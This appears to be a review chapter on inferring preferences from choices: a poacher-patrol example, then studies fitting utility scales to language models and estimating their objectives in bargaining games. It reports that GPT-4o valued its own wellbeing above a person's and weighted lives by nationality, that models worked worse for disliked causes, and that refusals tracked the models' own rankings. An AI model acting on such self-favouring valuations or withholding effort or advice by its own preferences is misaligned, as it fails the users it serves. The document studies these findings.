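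A fixed policy can fail to reveal which rewards an agent has. Suppose rangers patrol the north of a park on half of all days, and poachers know this but can't predict which days. For one poacher, the north is worth 4 without a patrol and 0 with one. For another, it is worth 2 either way. Both value the south at 2. The north is also worth 2 on average to each of them, so both go there half the time. If the rangers patrolled the north every day, the first poacher would go there only 12 per cent of the time, with a precision of 1, while the second would still go half the time. If the rangers keep to their usual schedule, they will never learn which poacher they face, and so whether daily patrols would deter him.

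Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, whichever fixed policy the leader uses, no method can guarantee a nearly optimal policy with more than even probability, however many responses it records. Their algorithm instead repeatedly estimates the follower's reward and chooses new policies that should draw out informative responses. After *K* rounds, the leader's loss is roughly proportional to 1/√*K*, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. They prove that no method can improve on this rate in the hardest games. In simulations, including one of wildlife protection, choosing informative policies improved both the reward estimates and the leader's results.

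The guarantee assumes that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the follower responds to each policy as a noisy maximiser, without considering what the leader will learn. The second assumption is doubtful for a real opponent. If the first poacher realised that the rangers were experimenting, he could keep going north half the time while they patrolled there every day. He would catch less during the experiment, but the rangers would conclude that patrols don't deter him. Once they stopped patrolling the north, each trip there would be worth 4 to him.

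## Inferring a language model's utilities from pairwise choices

Language models are convenient subjects for a preference test. Unlike the rangers, who have to wait for a poacher to respond to each new patrol, a researcher can ask a model thousands of questions in a day, swap the order of the options, change the wording, and clear the model's memory between questions. But the researcher mostly observes how the model answers when asked what it prefers, which may differ from what it would do if nobody asked.

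### From answers to a scale

Much recent work follows the procedure that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied to 23 models in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed the model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked it to reply with the letter of the one it would prefer. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to select the pairs likely to be most informative. They asked about each selected pair in both orders and pooled the answers to get the percentage of times the model chose each outcome.

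They then fit a *Thurstonian model*, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a number that varies from one question to the next, following a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The model being tested picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment, so

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) / √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the fitted means are 1 for a new library, 0 for a new park and −0.2 for a new stadium, with standard deviations of 1, 0.5 and 2. The formula then predicts that the model will choose the library over the park 81 per cent of the time, the park over the stadium 54 per cent, and the library over the stadium 70 per cent. The means are the *fitted utilities*. As in the logit model, the scale is arbitrary.

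To check the fit, researchers set some pairs aside and estimate the utilities from the rest. The *held-out accuracy* is the share of the pairs set aside in which the model usually chose the outcome with the higher mean utility. Guessing would score about 50 per cent.

### What the fitted scales seemed to show

Mazeika and colleagues found that held-out accuracy rose steadily with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples contained a cycle.

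Mazeika and colleagues also tested gambles and found that in larger models, the utility of a gamble, estimated from the model's choices, was closer to the average utility of its prizes. This check is useful because the gaps between fitted utilities otherwise depend on the assumed shape of the noise. Large models also valued intermediate situations roughly in proportion to how good their likely outcomes were. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

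Some of these values were disturbing. The researchers asked about different numbers of lives saved in different countries and fitted the curve *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b* for each country. According to these curves, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly.

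A lopsided exchange rate can come from a strong preference between nationalities or from low sensitivity to the numbers in the question. If two countries have the same *a*, one life in the second is worth e^((*b*₂ − *b*₁)/*a*) lives in the first. With a gap of 1.15 between the two values of *b*, the rate is about 10 to 1 if *a* is 0.5 and about 100 to 1 if *a* is 0.25.

Coherence alone also doesn't show that a model values the outcomes it ranks higher. A model that can reliably sort names alphabetically will give answers that fit a single scale almost perfectly, but this isn't evidence that it wants the world to contain more names beginning with A. Larger models answer many kinds of question more consistently, so we would expect coherence to rise with size whether they are reporting their own goals or applying a learned standard of which outcomes are better. Mazeika and colleagues also trained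 simple classifiers to read the fitted utilities from the models' internal activations, and these worked better on larger models. This shows that the information is present inside the model, but the model would need it to answer the questions under either explanation.

### Is one scale enough?

The Thurstonian model treats contradictions among a language model's choices as noise around one underlying order. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that the language model may instead be drawing on several orders, each consistent in itself. Suppose it uses one of three rankings with equal probability: A > B > C, B > C > A, or C > A > B. It will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. The pooled choices form a cycle even though each choice follows a consistent ranking.

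They tested seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on four sets of 50 items. Two sets, the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes, had correct answers. For the other two, the models had to choose which of two jokes was funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last set came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that put such dilemmas to the public.

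If a single utility scale with equal noise explains a model's answers, and the model usually picks A over B and B over C, then it should pick A over C at least as often as it picks A over B. In nearly every combination of model and task, Chawla and colleagues found more violations of this rule than chance would produce. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

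Chawla and colleagues say the violations rule out every model with a single scale and random noise, but such a model has to follow the rule only if its noise is the same for every item. In the library example, the library beats the park 81 per cent of the time and the stadium only 70 per cent, even though the park ranks above the stadium. Those figures come from a single Thurstonian scale whose standard deviations differ between items. Many of the violations might therefore be compatible with the version that Mazeika and colleagues used. A cycle like the one with the athlete is not, because a Thurstonian model always makes the outcome with the higher mean more likely to be chosen.

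The other evidence comes from prediction. Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five orderings and used it to predict choices on pairs left out of the fitting. In most cases the mixture matched or beat a single scale based on the logit formula. The gains were largest on the Moral Machine and half-lives, with little or no gain on jokes and populations. They did not compare the mixture with a single scale whose noise varies by item, and they acknowledge that they can't distinguish several orderings from noise that is correlated across items. So the equal-noise scale is inadequate for many of these models, but it is less clear that several orderings should replace it.

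Even if they are, the extra orderings may not be competing values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third among the 50 cities by population in two of its orderings and 41st in the one it used most. Population is a matter of fact, so this difference presumably doesn't reflect conflicting values. Some models also needed only one ordering for a task. Google's Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering in the Moral Machine, which protected children and pregnant women, but it had about three for jokes.

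These results don't necessarily conflict with the low rate of cycles in the earlier study. Chawla and colleagues used small and medium-sized models, and the items within each task were alike, while a list of 500 varied outcomes contains many pairs with an obvious winner. Held-out accuracy also depends only on which option won more often, so a scale can score well while getting the percentage of wins wrong. Those percentages matter to a user because she gets one answer, which may come from an ordering that the pooled ranking doesn't show.

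### Order, wording and the form of the question

Language models often favour an option because of where it appears. Asking in both orders and pooling the answers stops this bias from favouring one outcome overall, but it also discards information. If a model always answers "A", whichever outcome that is, the pooled answers split evenly and the fitted scale treats the model as indifferent, just as it would a model that is torn between the outcomes.

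Pooling the two orders can also shrink the estimated gaps between utilities. Suppose an outcome's advantage over its rival is 1 in units of noise, and being listed first adds 1 to either option. The model will choose that outcome 98 per cent of the time when it is listed first and 50 per cent when it is listed second. The pooled figure is 74 per cent, which implies an advantage of 0.64 instead of 1.

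To test whether such habits explained the cycles, Chawla and colleagues used four wordings, both orders of the options and random letters as labels, then repeated their analysis within each combination of wording and order. The excess violations remained. Wording can still change what the question is about. *Value Leakage* (2026) asks models to rate activities from 0 to 100 in several ways, including how much they would like the user to do the activity and how much they would enjoy it themselves. These ratings can differ, just as a person might be glad that a friend goes jogging without wanting to go along.

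Changing the question from a choice to a number is a harder test. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, August 2026) examined models that estimate what a person would pay, given a short description of that person's tastes. These estimates concern the person's preferences, not the model's own. Some software agents use them to choose on a customer's behalf.

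The researchers asked for the same information in two ways. Suppose a model says that a customer would pay up to $300 for hotel room X, which costs $250, and up to $240 for room Y, which costs $200. She would be $50 better off with X and $40 better off with Y, so Y would have to be $10 cheaper for her to be indifferent. The model should therefore answer minus $10 when asked directly for this price change. If it says that Y could cost $15 more, the two methods lead to different room recommendations.

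Ford and colleagues asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, 300 such questions about flights, apartments and hotels, repeating each question 15 times per model. Even when each item could have any dollar value, no set of values fitted five of the models' average answers in any of the nine combinations of setting and customer. For the sixth model, no set fitted in four of the nine. The best-fitting values were off by 2 to 6 per cent of the typical price for flights and apartments, and by 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. Depending on the model, the two methods disagreed significantly in 20 to 42 of 48 comparisons and clearly recommended opposite options in one to six.

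The test assumes that an item's dollar value to the customer doesn't depend on how much money she has left, which may be false for something as expensive as an apartment. People are inconsistent about prices too, and Ford and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Their results show that two reasonable ways of asking can yield different magnitudes, but not that a model's own fitted utilities are inconsistent. A researcher who wants to interpret the size of a utility gap should therefore measure it in more than one way.

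Rankings seem less sensitive to a change of format. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five unnamed frontier models about 72 entities that could receive donations. They derived a ranking from each model's pairwise choices, then asked the model to rank 36 of the entities in a single reply. The rank correlation between the two was 0.91 or 0.92 for every model, where 1 would mean identical orders. As a control, they asked for the entities in alphabetical order. The models did this almost perfectly, and the result was unrelated to the preference ranking, so the models were not simply defaulting to an arbitrary order.

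### Does the scale drive behaviour?

DeepSeek V3.2 ranks saving 60 giraffes far above saving one cockroach. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked whether a model like this would write a better essay if the reward were saving the giraffes.

They first repeated the pairwise procedure with seven models and four kinds of outcome: lives saved by religion, lives saved by nationality, animals saved, and political policies. Across the 28 combinations of model and outcome type, held-out accuracy averaged 0.944, with a low of 0.889. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese passages into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The researchers wrote two versions of each prompt, identical except that one named an outcome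 from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other named one from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two entries without seeing the outcomes.

The table gives the share of comparisons that the first-named version won, leaving out ties.

| Comparison | Share won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
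| Appeal for maximum effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
| Preferred outcome against a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

The preferred outcome did not reliably improve any model's work on any task. This could mean only that the judges can't recognise better work, or that the models can't produce it. The appeal for effort counts against both explanations, since it raised quality in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. In that comparison, both versions promised to fund care at a children's hospital, and only one urged the model to do its best. The version without the appeal is also the baseline in the last row, so the models had room to improve on that baseline, but preferred outcomes did not lead them to do so.

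The harmful outcomes, such as funding for bioweapons research, test whether models respond to what their entry will pay for. They evidently do, because they wrote worse entries when the outcome was harmful, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference, and larger gaps in fitted utility did not reliably increase the preferred side's share of wins.

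This last check is weaker than it looks because the researchers set the models to give their most likely answer every time during elicitation, so repeating a question reveals no noise. The sizes of the utility gaps therefore depend on contradictions between the two orders of presentation and between different pairs. If a model never contradicted itself, its choices would reveal only a ranking.

The main comparison also has limits. More than half of the 8,400 pairs ended in ties. The interval excludes a large effect of preferred outcomes but is consistent with their winning 53 per cent of the decided cases. Zhou and Ackerman also report null results on coding and mathematics benchmarks, but these add little because, according to *do llms have desires*, an online post about the study, direct appeals for effort did not raise scores on such benchmarks either.

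A more serious limitation is that most of the less preferred outcomes were still good. A model with ordinary values would rather save a thousand people than one, but it would want to do both. A fitted scale has no natural zero, so it can't show which outcomes a model would rather prevent. Only the policies included many outcomes of that kind, such as a nationwide ban on abortion. The preferred side clearly did better only in the comparisons with the widest gaps, and the post notes that this was entirely due to policies. It attributes the difference to worse work for disliked policies, since work for well-liked policies was no better than work with no outcome attached. Along with the results for harmful outcomes, this suggests that models may put in less effort for bad outcomes without trying harder for good ones.

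### Advice, refusals and persistence

Slama and colleagues found a much closer link between models' preferences and their donation advice. They asked the models which of two entities a user should donate to, without telling them to follow their own preferences. The resulting rankings correlated with the preference rankings at 0.94 to 0.98. When a user wanted to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

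These figures are high partly because the questions are so similar. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" both require comparing the same two entities. The second prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have led the models to use their own preferences.

Refusals are a less direct measure of preference. Models often declined to recommend a donation, and the researchers repeated each request up to 100 times until they got an answer. All five models refused more often when the entities ranked lower in their preferences, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three of the models nearly always said the choice was personal when they declined to advise on their favourite entities, but gave this reason only 51 to 61 per cent of the time for their least favourite.

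This pattern could arise without the preference causing the refusal. If developers train a model to avoid controversial organisations, it may both rank them low and decline to recommend them. One could test this by comparing models that rank the same entities differently. If each model refuses most often for the entities low in its own ranking, a shared standard of what is controversial can't be the whole explanation. Such models may be hard to find, since Mazeika and colleagues report that models' utilities become more alike as the models get larger.

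Preferences had mixed effects on performance. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and each prompt said that correct answers would let the user donate prize money to a named entity. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. The researchers found no effect on longer, multi-step tasks, but *Value Leakage* reports that models' persistence in a task that leads to a donation depends on who receives the money. Persistence involves deciding whether to continue, so it may respond to preferences even when the quality of each step does not. Fitted preferences can also fail to predict decisions in games, where *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) finds the most consistent errors in the player's own payoff.

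### Telling the explanations apart

The fitted utilities may only summarise how a model answers questions about which outcome is better. That would explain the donation advice, which is another such question, and the lack of any effect on essays. It explains the refusals less well, though controversy might account for those.

Alternatively, the preferences may guide what a model chooses but not how hard it works. People usually work harder for what they care about. But developers train language models to produce good work whatever it is for, which could make a model's effort independent of its preferences. This explanation best fits the advice, the refusals and the essays taken together, although the first explanation fits the advice and the essays equally well.

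The models may also have doubted that a sponsor would really save 60 giraffes because of an essay, as a commenter on *do llms have desires* objected. The post's author replied that harmful outcomes changed behaviour in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' written reasoning rarely expressed suspicion. The change in behaviour is not decisive, because a model trained to avoid anything to do with bioweapons might write worse even if it thought the competition was invented. The lack of suspicion in the written reasoning is better evidence, though a model may not write down every doubt.

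An experiment with believable stakes could separate these explanations. In one condition, a software agent chooses between two equally difficult tasks without being asked what it prefers, and finishing either one triggers a real donation that the agent can check. In another, the experimenter assigns the task and varies only who receives the donation. The assigned task is one on which agents are known to do better when asked to try harder.

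| Explanation | Which task the agent picks | How well it does an assigned task |
|---|---|---|
| The utilities only summarise answers | Unrelated to its ranking | Unrelated to its ranking |
| They guide choices but not effort | Follows its ranking | Unrelated to its ranking |
| The models doubted the earlier incentives | Follows its ranking | Follows its ranking |

The experimenter should also run both conditions with a donation that the agent cannot verify. If doubt was the problem, the ranking should predict the quality of the agent's work only when the agent can verify the donation.

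An agent might still treat the choice between tasks as a question about which charity is better. The experimenter could guard against this by making the task with the preferred donation longer, much as Andreoni and Miller varied the price of giving. An agent that accepts 20 extra steps to fund its favourite charity, but not 50, shows how much work the donation is worth to it, which its answers to pairwise questions do not show.

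## Inferring a language model's objective from bargaining games

In a bargaining game, a language model can usually give another player more points only by keeping fewer, so its choices show how many it will give up to benefit the other player. The sacrifice is notional, because the model can't spend the points. Its offers also depend on what it expects the other player to accept, as Manski pointed out for human proposers.

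### Fairness parameters from offers

In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) tested Gemma-7B, a small open model that Google released in 2024, on both sides of the ultimatum game. The sums to be split ranged from 2 to 10, and the model played each game 100 times. They then fitted the Fehr-Schmidt function, in which *α* measures dislike of getting less than the other player and *β* measures dislike of getting more. They estimated *α* from the lowest offer that the model accepted more than half the time, and *β* from its average offer. Their estimates were 0.45 for *α* and 0.54 for *β*, whereas in people *α* is usually larger.

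The estimate of *α* is hard to reconcile with Gemma's behaviour. Gemma accepted almost any positive offer, but a responder with an *α* of 0.45 would refuse an offer of 2 out of 10, because its utility from accepting, 2 − 0.45 × 6, is negative. Accepting 1 out of 10 requires an *α* of at most 1/8.

A deeper problem with the estimate of *β* is that Gemma's offers have more than one possible explanation. When the researchers gave the players male or female names, Gemma offered between 46 and 48 per cent on average. A *β* above ½ would explain such offers, but so would an expectation that other players would refuse low ones. Corazzini and colleagues didn't ask Gemma what it expected. Its offers are strong evidence of fairness if it expected other players to accept as readily as it did, but they reveal little about *β* if it expected them to refuse low offers, as people often do. Gemma may also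 have given "about half" as the familiar answer, without calculating anything.

### Asking a model what it expects

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) asked the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o for its choices and beliefs in six simplified ultimatum games. In each game, the proposer could either give both players 50 points or propose an unequal split. If the responder refused the unequal split, both got 10. The table adds the points a selfish proposer with GPT-4o's average beliefs would expect from proposing the unequal split.

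| Unequal split (proposer/responder) | Stated chance of acceptance | Expected points from proposing it | GPT-4o chose the equal split | GPT-4o accepted the unequal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 72% | 46.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 65/35 | 71% | 49.1 | 96% | 100% |
| 70/30 | 69% | 51.4 | 100% | 100% |
| 75/25 | 66% | 52.9 | 94% | 100% |
| 80/20 | 61% | 52.7 | 94% | 96% |
| 85/15 | 36% | 37.0 | 92% | 54% |

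With these beliefs, a selfish proposer would choose the equal split in three of the six games and gain less than 3 points by deviating from it in the others. GPT-4o's equal splits are therefore weak evidence of fairness. They would look like stronger evidence to an analyst who ignored the stated beliefs and assumed that GPT-4o correctly predicted its copies' responses. A copy always accepted 75/25, so on that assumption GPT-4o knowingly gave up 25 points by splitting equally.

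The stated beliefs may not be the ones that guided the choices. Lu and colleagues limited each reply to 20 characters, so GPT-4o had no room to write out reasoning that connected its beliefs to its choices. Human subjects in the same games expected others to behave roughly as they did. But GPT-4o cooperated almost every time it moved first in a prisoner's dilemma, while putting the chance that another player would do the same at about one-half.

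Some choices don't depend on beliefs. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, after the first player had cooperated, the second player could choose 45 points each, or 90 for itself and 10 for the other. GPT-4o chose the even split 90 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the human subjects. Neither selfishness nor maximising the total explains this, because the uneven split gives the second player more points and has a higher total. In the Fehr-Schmidt function, choosing the even split requires a *β* above 0.56.

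Yet the gain from defecting hardly affected GPT-4o's choices. When another version of the game cut that gain from 45 points to 5, GPT-4o's cooperation rate rose from 90 to 98 per cent, while the human rate rose from 15 to 50. A fixed rule of cooperating with anyone who cooperates fits GPT-4o's choices about as well as a strong dislike of being ahead. Lu and colleagues estimated a *β* of 0.61 for GPT-4o from all the games, against 0.24 for people, but they describe such estimates as "pseudo-true", meaning that they best fit the behaviour within the assumed model and may not be GPT-4o's real preferences.

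Two OpenAI models from 2025, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated in the same games, although they accepted ultimatum offers. They may have had a different objective, but OpenAI built them to reason before they answer, so part of the difference in behavior may come from how they turned an objective into a choice.

### Estimating preferences and errors together

In October 2026, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* tried to estimate an objective and a way of choosing at the same time. It covers three recent open-weight models: Google's Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. Apart from a constant that sets the units, the assumed utility function is

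*U* = *m*[(1 − *a*)*s* + *ao*] − *q*|*s* − *o*| + *nE*,

where *s* is the model's own payment, *o* is its partner's, and *E* is an environmental outcome that the game reports separately from the money. The weight on money is *m*, and *a* is the partner's share of that weight, so a player with an *a* of 0 ignores the partner's payment and one with an *a* of ½ counts both payments equally. The weight on the gap is *q*, and the weight on the environment is *n*. The sizes of *m*, *q* and *n* must add up to 1, which fixes the scale.

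Five more parameters describe how the model chooses. They are its precision in the logit formula, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it considers only the current round, how strongly it tends to repeat its last action, and how often it picks at random.

The models played three games of one to five rounds, and each player received 10 new tokens per round. In the *public goods game*, contributions benefit both players. In the *collective-risk dilemma*, players may lose some of what they keep if their joint contribution falls below a threshold. In the *common-pool resource dilemma*, players draw on a shared stock that can collapse. The prompt disclosed the scripted partner's rule, so the researchers didn't have to guess what the model expected its partner to do.

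Inferring the model's objective required separating selfishness from short-sightedness. Suppose each token contributed to the public good returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, and the partner copies the model's previous contribution. A selfish player who looks ahead contributes everything until the last round, because it loses 0.4 on each token now but gains 0.8 in the next round. A selfish player who considers only the current round contributes nothing. In the last round, looking ahead makes no difference. The player loses 0.4 on each token and the partner gains 0.8, so a player who cares only about the two payments, with weight *a* on the partner's and 1 − *a* on its own, contributes if *a* is above 1/3.

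For comparison, the researchers gave the same models 15 preference tests, including budgets like Andreoni and Miller's. When the prompt assigned no role, all three models weighted the recipient's payment in these tests about as heavily as their own. In every game, however, *a* was close to zero. The weight on the environment was also lower in the games than in the tests, and the weight on the gap was near zero in both.

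Poor planning alone can't explain the change. The researchers used the preferences fitted to the tests to predict choices in the last round of each game. In all three games, each model earned more for itself than predicted, and the difference was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game. A habit of repeating earlier choices could still contribute to this result, except in games with only one round.

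### Two objectives, or one in two contexts?

Each model might have one objective for preference tests and another for games, or a single objective that depends on the situation. With a single objective, for example, a model might be generous to a passive recipient but not to a partner who receives 10 tokens a round and makes its own decisions. Both accounts fit the observed choices equally well until someone specifies which feature of the situation matters and uses it to predict a new case.

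The games seem to have something in common. When the models had assigned roles, parameters fitted in one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the model played its role perfectly. But without roles, all three models put more weight on the environment in the collective-risk dilemma than in the resource dilemma, so a single "game objective" doesn't fit all the results either.

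The choice model could also be wrong. Preference tests usually list what each person will get, but in the games the language model has to work this out from the rules. A language model that calculates its own payment but not its partner's will look selfish in the games even if it values both equally. None of the five choice parameters represents this error, because they all assume that the language model evaluates both payments equally well. The researchers acknowledge that fitting preferences and errors jointly might not separate them uniquely.

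An experiment could distinguish a change in concern from a failure to calculate. A last round with a known partner differs from a dictator game only in how it is described. With the returns above and a partner who contributes 5 tokens, the model ends with 14 and the partner with 8 if the model contributes nothing, and they end with 10 and 16 if it contributes all 10 tokens. An experimenter could present the 11 possible outcomes as a plain menu, as a game with the payments printed beside each contribution, or as a game with only the rules.

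If the model is selfish only when it sees the rules alone, it probably failed to work out its partner's payment. If it is generous on the menu but selfish in both versions of the game, the description changes its choices, and no utility function over the payments can fit all of them. The October study presented each game in only one way, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

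### Missed agreements

A related experiment shows how much difference a printed summary can make. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had copies of Qwen3-Next-80B, an Alibaba model, represent three groups and told each copy to earn as much as possible for its group. One representative publicly asked for a particular plan, a second chose which plan to put to a vote, and then everyone voted. If anyone voted no, every group received its fallback payoff. One game had these plans:

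| | P1 (requested) | P4 | P2 (offered) | P3 (fallback) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's group | 51 | 57 | 77 | 41 |
| Requesting group | 58 | 47 | 33 | 42 |
| Third group | 60 | 50 | 71 | 42 |
| Groups that gain | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The proposer offered P2, the requesting group's representative vetoed it, and everyone got the fallback. If the proposer foresaw the veto, it chose the fallback's 41 points over the 57 its group could have had from P4, and left both other groups worse off. If it was maximising its group's expected payoff, it must have thought there was at least a 44 per cent chance that the other representative would accept a nine-point loss.

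Ali ran 60 such games, each with two copies of the proposer. Both copies saw the payoffs, the request and a reminder that the offer needed three "yes" votes. One copy also saw how many groups would gain from each plan. The copy without these counts proposed a plan that benefited everyone in 6 of the games, compared with 31 for the copy that had them. Voters approved all 37 of these offers and vetoed the other 83, each of which would have made one group lose points.

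The proposer could work out the counts from the payoffs, and both copies had the same instructions, so a difference in objectives is unlikely to explain the change from 6 to 31. In 54 of the 60 games without counts, the proposer offered the plan that paid its own group the most, as if the other groups had no vote. These offers served the proposers' own groups badly, though an observer who saw only the offers might call the proposers greedy. Under the same rule, a greedy proposer who understood the vote would have offered a plan like P4.

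The offers made with the counts don't show that the proposers began to reason about votes. Proposers with the counts made a mutually beneficial offer 52 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from picking one of the four plans at random. As Ali notes, they could have succeeded by choosing any plan marked "3". Only 14 of them chose the mutually beneficial plan that was best for their own group, while 17 chose the requested plan, which paid their group less. Those 17 may have wanted to grant the request, or may not have distinguished between two plans with the same count.

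In earlier games with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, outcomes depended heavily on the voting rule. The model played 12 games with conflicting interests, each in two versions that differed in whether the proposer saw the other representatives' messages. When two votes were enough, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and each left at least one group worse off than the fallback. When all three had to agree, only two offers passed, and both benefited everyone. Ali later asked for new offers in the 12 games that required unanimity. With the standard instructions, one of the 12 offers was a compromise. Nine were compromises when proposers had an aid that counted the gainers and told them to assume that representatives vote for gains and against losses. Because the aid supplied both a calculation and a belief about how representatives vote, the comparison can't show which of them the proposers had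 lacked.

### System prompts and wording

A dictator doesn't have to predict anyone's vote, so a wrong prediction can't affect its choice. In *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues asked eight models, all now old, to divide money or goods with another participant. They used ten neutral wordings of the task and varied the amount, the unit and the *system prompt* (the standing instructions a developer places before a user's message). Most models usually split evenly, whereas people give away about 28 per cent on average.

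Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference to most models. But a much longer one, written for DeepSeek's chatbot, made Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini much more generous. Gemini also gave away far more when the researchers wrote the currency as "BTC" than when they wrote "Bitcoin". A fixed weight on the other person's payment can't explain that difference. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an even split throughout.

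A model that consistently splits the sum evenly as dictator may prefer equal payments, or it may be giving a safe default answer. Tripling the value of gifts would distinguish the two, because a model that wants equal payments would then give a quarter of the sum, while one that follows a rule of giving half would still give half.

### Differences between models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models performed similarly in coordination games, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Which developer made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or reasoning ability. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 per cent of the sum, and OpenAI's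 newest models offered less.

The models received the same game prompts, so these differences must come from the models. But they aren't lasting traits of a developer's models. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. Among Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3. The newest models in the comparison date from early 2026, and their successors may differ just as much.

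A cooperation rate also counts cooperation from different motives together, and the last round of a repeated game can help to separate them. In Affonso's ten-round prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round of such games and more than half the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth. A selfish player would do much the same if it expected the other player to reward cooperation.

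Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth round. Defecting there earns more points whatever the other player does, so no belief about the other player's move could make cooperation the higher-scoring choice. Affonso suggests that these models may treat cooperation as a goal in itself, but allows that they may not reason backwards from the end of the game. To see that defecting scores higher in the tenth round, they only need to notice that no more rounds follow. An experimenter could print this reminder beside the two options, as Ali printed the counts, and see how much of the cooperation remains.

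Constant defection isn't clear evidence of selfishness either. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3 per cent of the time in every round. Some opponents used *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Against such an opponent, defecting in all ten rounds earns 14 points, while cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns 32. A selfish player who always defects must have misjudged the opponent or failed to plan ahead. Constant defection could also come from a player who wants to outscore the opponent, even if that means earning fewer points.

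### Model, prompt or role?

If a model had a fixed objective, assigning it a role would change little. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told six older models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, to be greedy, fair or selfless in ultimatum games with up to five rounds of offers. In a version corrected in October 2026, they report that the agents almost always chose a strategy that matched their role, but that the outcomes for greedy and selfless agents fell short of expectations. The researchers had expected greedy proposers to keep at least 70 per cent in the opening offer and selfless proposers to keep at most 30 per cent.

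Yadav and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences moderates extreme behaviour. Fear of refusal would explain moderation in greedy proposers equally well, because an agent that wants as much as possible has a reason to ask for less if it expects the responder to say no. But few responders would refuse an offer for being too generous, so fear of refusal is a poor explanation for moderation in selfless proposers.

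GPT-4o was harder to redirect in Lu and colleagues' experiments. It still cooperated at high rates when the system prompt described it as purely self-interested, and its choices didn't become properly sensitive to the payoffs.

The three models in the October 2026 study followed their roles much more closely. The researchers wrote 24 roles with different priorities, and the correlations between intended and estimated weights were 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games. Across the games, the estimate of *a* averaged 0.05 for roles that gave the partner's payment no weight and 0.93 for roles that gave it all the weight on money. But finer distinctions largely disappeared. Roles with intended weights on money of one-third and one-half had average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48.

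These experiments therefore recover the objective of a particular model under a particular prompt. The 25-model comparison suggests that a model's training matters a great deal when it has no assigned role. An explicit role can override much of the model's default behavior, but how much depends on the model and the game. An experimenter could measure each influence by having every model play the same games under every combination of system prompt and role.

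Estimates for the same model in the same role can differ between games. When the researchers told the three models to care only about the environment, the average estimated weight on the environment was 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.42 in the resource dilemma. A company that tested such an agent only in the collective-risk dilemma would expect it to protect a shared resource much more consistently than it did in the resource dilemma.

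## Testing inference on AI systems whose objective is known

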